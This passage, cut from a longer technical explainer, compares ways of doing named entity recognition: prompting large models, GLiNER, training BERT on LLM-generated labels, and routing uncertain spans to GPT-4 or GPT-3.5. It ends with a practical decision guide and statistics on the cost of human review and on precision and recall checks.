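where S is 1 if the answer follows the format and uses only allowed types, and 0 otherwise. A valid answer with an F1 of 0.8 earns 9. So does an answer with an F1 of 0.9 that includes one forbidden type. Training with this reward encourages valid output but can't guarantee it as a mask can.

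Without demonstrations, ReasoningNER averaged 74.7 on the five fields of CrossNER. The ordinary Qwen3-8B, which also reasons before answering, averaged 66.1, so the special training added about nine points. The researchers emphasise a larger lead of 12.3 points over GPT-4 across seven datasets, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, and two of those datasets, on films and restaurants, also supplied examples for the third stage. GPT-4 still scored higher on restaurants, 59.7 to 56.8.

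### Prompting as a way to make training data

A large model can also label training text for a small one. For each field of CrossNER, Zhang and colleagues put 100 human-labelled sentences into a prompt and had DeepSeek-V3 label 2,000 more. Half of the new sentences closely matched the human-labelled ones, and half were random. DeepSeek rechecked the 50% with the lowest confidence, using the separate prompts for spurious, missing and mistyped entities. The researchers then trained BERT on the result.

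The table compares this method with others on the same five fields. Different groups ran these tests, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Human-labelled sentences per field | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 0 | 62.2 |
| GLiNER, largest version from Knowledgator | 0 | 67.0 |
| ReasoningNER | 0 | 74.7 |
| GLiNER, fine-tuned | 100 | 77.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 100 | 79.4 |
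| DeepSeek-V3, prompted, with the three checks | 100 | 81.9 |
| BERT, trained on DeepSeek's labels | 100 | 84.8 |

The student, BERT, most likely beats the teacher that wrote its labels because training averages out the teacher's random mistakes. For example, DeepSeek labeled "regression analysis" a field of study in one sentence where the reference labels it a task. Suppose a prompted DeepSeek makes this mistake 20% of the time. A student that trained on five sentences containing the phrase and learned the most common label would be wrong only 6% of the time, if the mistakes were independent. This works like majority voting, but across sentences instead of repeated runs. It doesn't correct mistakes that the teacher makes every time, because the student learns those too.

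The student also gets 2,000 sentences from the field, while the teacher gets 100, and a tagger can't break the output format. Zhang and colleagues did not separate these explanations. One test would be to put the sentences DeepSeek labelled back into its prompt as extra demonstrations. If DeepSeek then matched the student, the additional text would explain the student's advantage.

The comparison with direct prompting is reasonably fair, because both methods used the same DeepSeek model and the same human labels, and the student's only extra resource was unlabelled text, which most teams have. But that text came from the Wikipedia collection that accompanies CrossNER, so it probably resembles the test sentences more closely than a company's unlabelled text would resemble its future documents.

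The comparison with other trained systems is weaker. Zhang and colleagues report a gain of about 10 points over the best existing methods, but they measure it against a system that averaged 75.4. ProgGen, an earlier method that also uses a language model to generate training data, averaged 78.5 when they ran it, which reduces the gain to about six points. GLiNER was fine-tuned without the 2,000 extra sentences and might have scored much higher with them. The researchers copied most of the other scores from earlier papers, whose systems often used additional labelled data for tuning.

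The method is cheap. Zhang and colleagues put human labelling at $42.85 per 100 sentences, a 2023 price, and machine labelling at $0.41. At those prices, labelling 100 sentences by hand and 2,000 by machine would cost about $51 before the extra checks, while labelling 2,000 by hand would cost $857. Prompting for every sentence in a collection of a million would cost about $4,100, whereas BERT could process them on the team's own hardware. The method also needs little data. In the two fields where Zhang and colleagues varied the amounts, F1 levelled off at 75 to 100 human-labelled sentences and about 2,500 machine-labelled ones. A student trained on labels from a 7-billion-parameter teacher performed much worse.

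An extractor trained on a language model's labels is limited by how well that model understands the task. Ul Haq, Rigoni and Sperduti (2025), in *LLMs as Data Annotators*, trained RoBERTa on labels from several models and, for comparison, on human labels. With the best machine labels, F1 was 1.2 points lower than with human labels on WNUT 2017, 2.7 lower on CoNLL-2003 and about 3 lower on GUM, a collection of varied genres. On SKILLSPAN, which marks soft skills in job advertisements, the best F1 with machine labels was 34.1, far below the result with human labels. The likely reason is the familiar difficulty with long phrases that have no obvious boundary, since entities average 4.7 tokens in SKILLSPAN and 1.6 in CoNLL-2003. Even the good results needed more human work than Zhang and colleagues' method, because the program chose its demonstrations from a human-labelled 30% of each training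 set, or about 4,200 sentences for CoNLL-2003.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a large model

In 2023, Ma and colleagues compared prompting with small fine-tuned models on nine datasets. Prompting did better only when there were few types and very few examples of each, and it was much slower. RoBERTa took 1.4 seconds to extract relations from 500 sentences on one graphics card, while OpenAI's Codex took 152 seconds over the internet. To find words that report an event, RoBERTa took 6.6 seconds and Codex took 172. Hardware and services have changed since then, but a large model with a long prompt still needs far more computation per sentence than a small fine-tuned model.

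They then combined the two. A small model gives each candidate span a probability for every label, including "none". If the highest probability is above a threshold, that label is kept. Otherwise, a large model gets a multiple-choice question with the three most likely labels and "none" as options, plus four worked examples. For instance, the large model has to classify "The New Yorker", in a sentence about a journalist's assignment, as a broadcast programme, a written work, a media organisation or no entity.

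The table gives F1 scores with GPT-4 as the large model. The bare prompt has no worked examples and lists every label instead of only the three most likely.

| Task | Small models alone | GPT-4 on doubtful cases, full prompt | GPT-4 on doubtful cases, bare prompt | GPT-4 on all cases, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NER, 66 types | 62.6 | 63.6 | 62.4 | 12.5 |
| Relation extraction | 74.1 | 75.9 | 73.8 | 59.9 |
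| Event words | 66.5 | 67.8 | 66.5 | 5.4 |

The gains are small because GPT-4 was given fewer than 10% of the cases, which also cut time and cost by 80% to 90% compared with prompting for everything. Letting GPT-4 decide every case made the results much worse. In the NER data, non-entities outnumber entities by more than nine to one among the candidates that the small model classifies with high confidence, but by only 1.3 to one among the low-confidence ones. A large model that tends to label too many candidates as entities therefore makes most of its mistakes on the easy cases.

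Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LinkNER*, used a similar arrangement, with GPT-3.5 classifying the spans that a small model was unsure about. To set the threshold, they used validation data to find the level of uncertainty at which GPT-3.5 became more accurate than the small model. These are the results for a BERT-base model trained to report its own uncertainty:

| Dataset | Small model alone | GPT-3.5 alone | Combined | Share sent to GPT-3.5 |
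|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 92.0 | 67.1 | 93.1 | 2.8% |
| OntoNotes | 88.7 | 51.2 | 89.7 | 1.6% |
| JNLPBA (genes and proteins) | 76.4 | 41.3 | 84.6 | 50.4% |
| WNUT 2017 | 51.7 | 42.5 | 73.0 | 85.1% |

On ordinary news, the large model adds about a point. It adds much more on text full of names that the small model has never seen, but there the small model is unsure about most spans, so most go to the large model and little is saved. A better measure of uncertainty helps. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measured a small model's uncertainty by running it several times with random parts switched off. They sent only 13.8% of the WNUT 2017 spans to GPT-3.5, and F1 still rose from 49.1 to 66.7.

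The WNUT 2017 scores should be treated with some caution because GPT-4o, a stronger model, reached only 57.5 on that dataset with 500 demonstrations. Part of the difference may be that choosing a type for a given span is easier than finding the span, but a result this far above the others needs replication.

Neither system can recover an entity that the small model misses with high confidence. If the small model labels a surname as an ordinary word with high confidence, the system never sends that case to the large model.

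### How to choose

The options differ in more than accuracy:

| Option | Labels needed for training or demonstrations | Cost and speed per text | Adding a type | Trading precision for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted large model | none to several hundred | expensive, slow | edit the prompt | difficult |
| GLiNER | none, better with about 100 | cheap, fast | add a name | change the threshold |
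| Fine-tuned encoder | hundreds, or about 100 plus machine labels | cheapest, fastest | label and retrain | change the threshold |
| Fine-tuned decoder | a thousand or more | needs large graphics cards | label and retrain | difficult |
| Encoder, with a large model for doubtful cases | as for the encoder | slightly above the encoder if few cases are doubtful | label and retrain | change the encoder's threshold |

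A sensible order of decisions follows from this. The numbers are rough, because the point at which training overtakes prompting varies between tasks.

1. Label a test set of whole documents before choosing anything. Measure a good prompt on it, and GLiNER as well if the text is confidential or plentiful. On international law, a prompt with five demonstrations beat encoders trained on 2,110 sentences, so it is worth finding out whether more labels are needed at all.
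2. While the list of types is still changing, keep prompting, because a prompt takes only minutes to edit. Prompting also suits a one-off job of a few thousand texts.
3. Once the types are settled, count the labels. With fewer than about 100 labelled sentences, put them all in the prompt. In Ye and Mitchell's biomedical test, prompting won with 40 labelled abstracts and lost with 100.
4. With about 100 labels and a large volume of text, have a large model label a few thousand sentences and train an encoder on them. Check a sample of the machine labels first, especially for types that are long phrases.
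5. With a thousand labels or more, fine-tune an encoder. Try a decoder as well if there are dozens of types and the hardware is available.
6. Decide how much a person should check by comparing the cost of checking with the cost of a mistake.

For the last step, suppose that checking an entity costs $0.10 and that a wrong entity in the database costs $5. Checking pays when the chance of an error is above $0.10 / $5, or 2%. An extractor with 96% precision is wrong 4% of the time, so a person should check everything it returns unless calibrated probabilities are available to identify the safer entities. If a wrong entity costs only $1, the threshold rises to 10%, and it makes sense to check only the doubtful entities.

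The unit that matters may be a whole record instead of a single entity. Suppose a contract record has ten fields and each is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

so 40% of the records contain a mistake. If errors cluster in a few difficult contracts, more records will be perfect, up to 95%. If they are spread so that no record has more than one, only half will be. For 95% of records to be fully correct under independence, each field has to be right about 99.5% of the time. An accuracy that sounds excellent for one field can therefore still leave a person with a great many contracts to correct.

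A small check can also make an extractor look better than it is. Suppose a reviewer examines 500 randomly chosen entities from the output and finds 480 correct. The measured precision p is 0.96. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true precision, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with n = 500 and z = 1.96. This gives 93.9% to 97.4%. The true precision could be 94%, so the check does not establish that it is at least 95%. The reviewer would have needed 485 correct out of 500, or the same 96% from a sample of about 1,800. Entities from the same document often share the same mistake, which makes the real uncertainty larger still.

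That check cannot detect omissions because its sample contains only what the extractor returned. To estimate recall, someone has to read a random sample of whole documents, including those where the extractor returned nothing, and mark every entity before looking at the extractor's output. The sample also has to be large, because an extractor that found all 300 entities the reader marked could still be missing about 1% of entities in general.

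Both checks need to be repeated whenever the model or prompt changes, with precision and recall measured for each type, because overall F1 can stay the same while performance on one type drops sharply. The test set should include texts with nothing to extract, as well as texts with many entities to show whether answers now get cut off. Any threshold for sending cases to human review or a large model also needs to be set again, because it depends on how accurate both models are. A trained extractor that runs on the team's own hardware doesn't change without notice, but the incoming text can, so the extractor needs the same checks when a new kind of document arrives.
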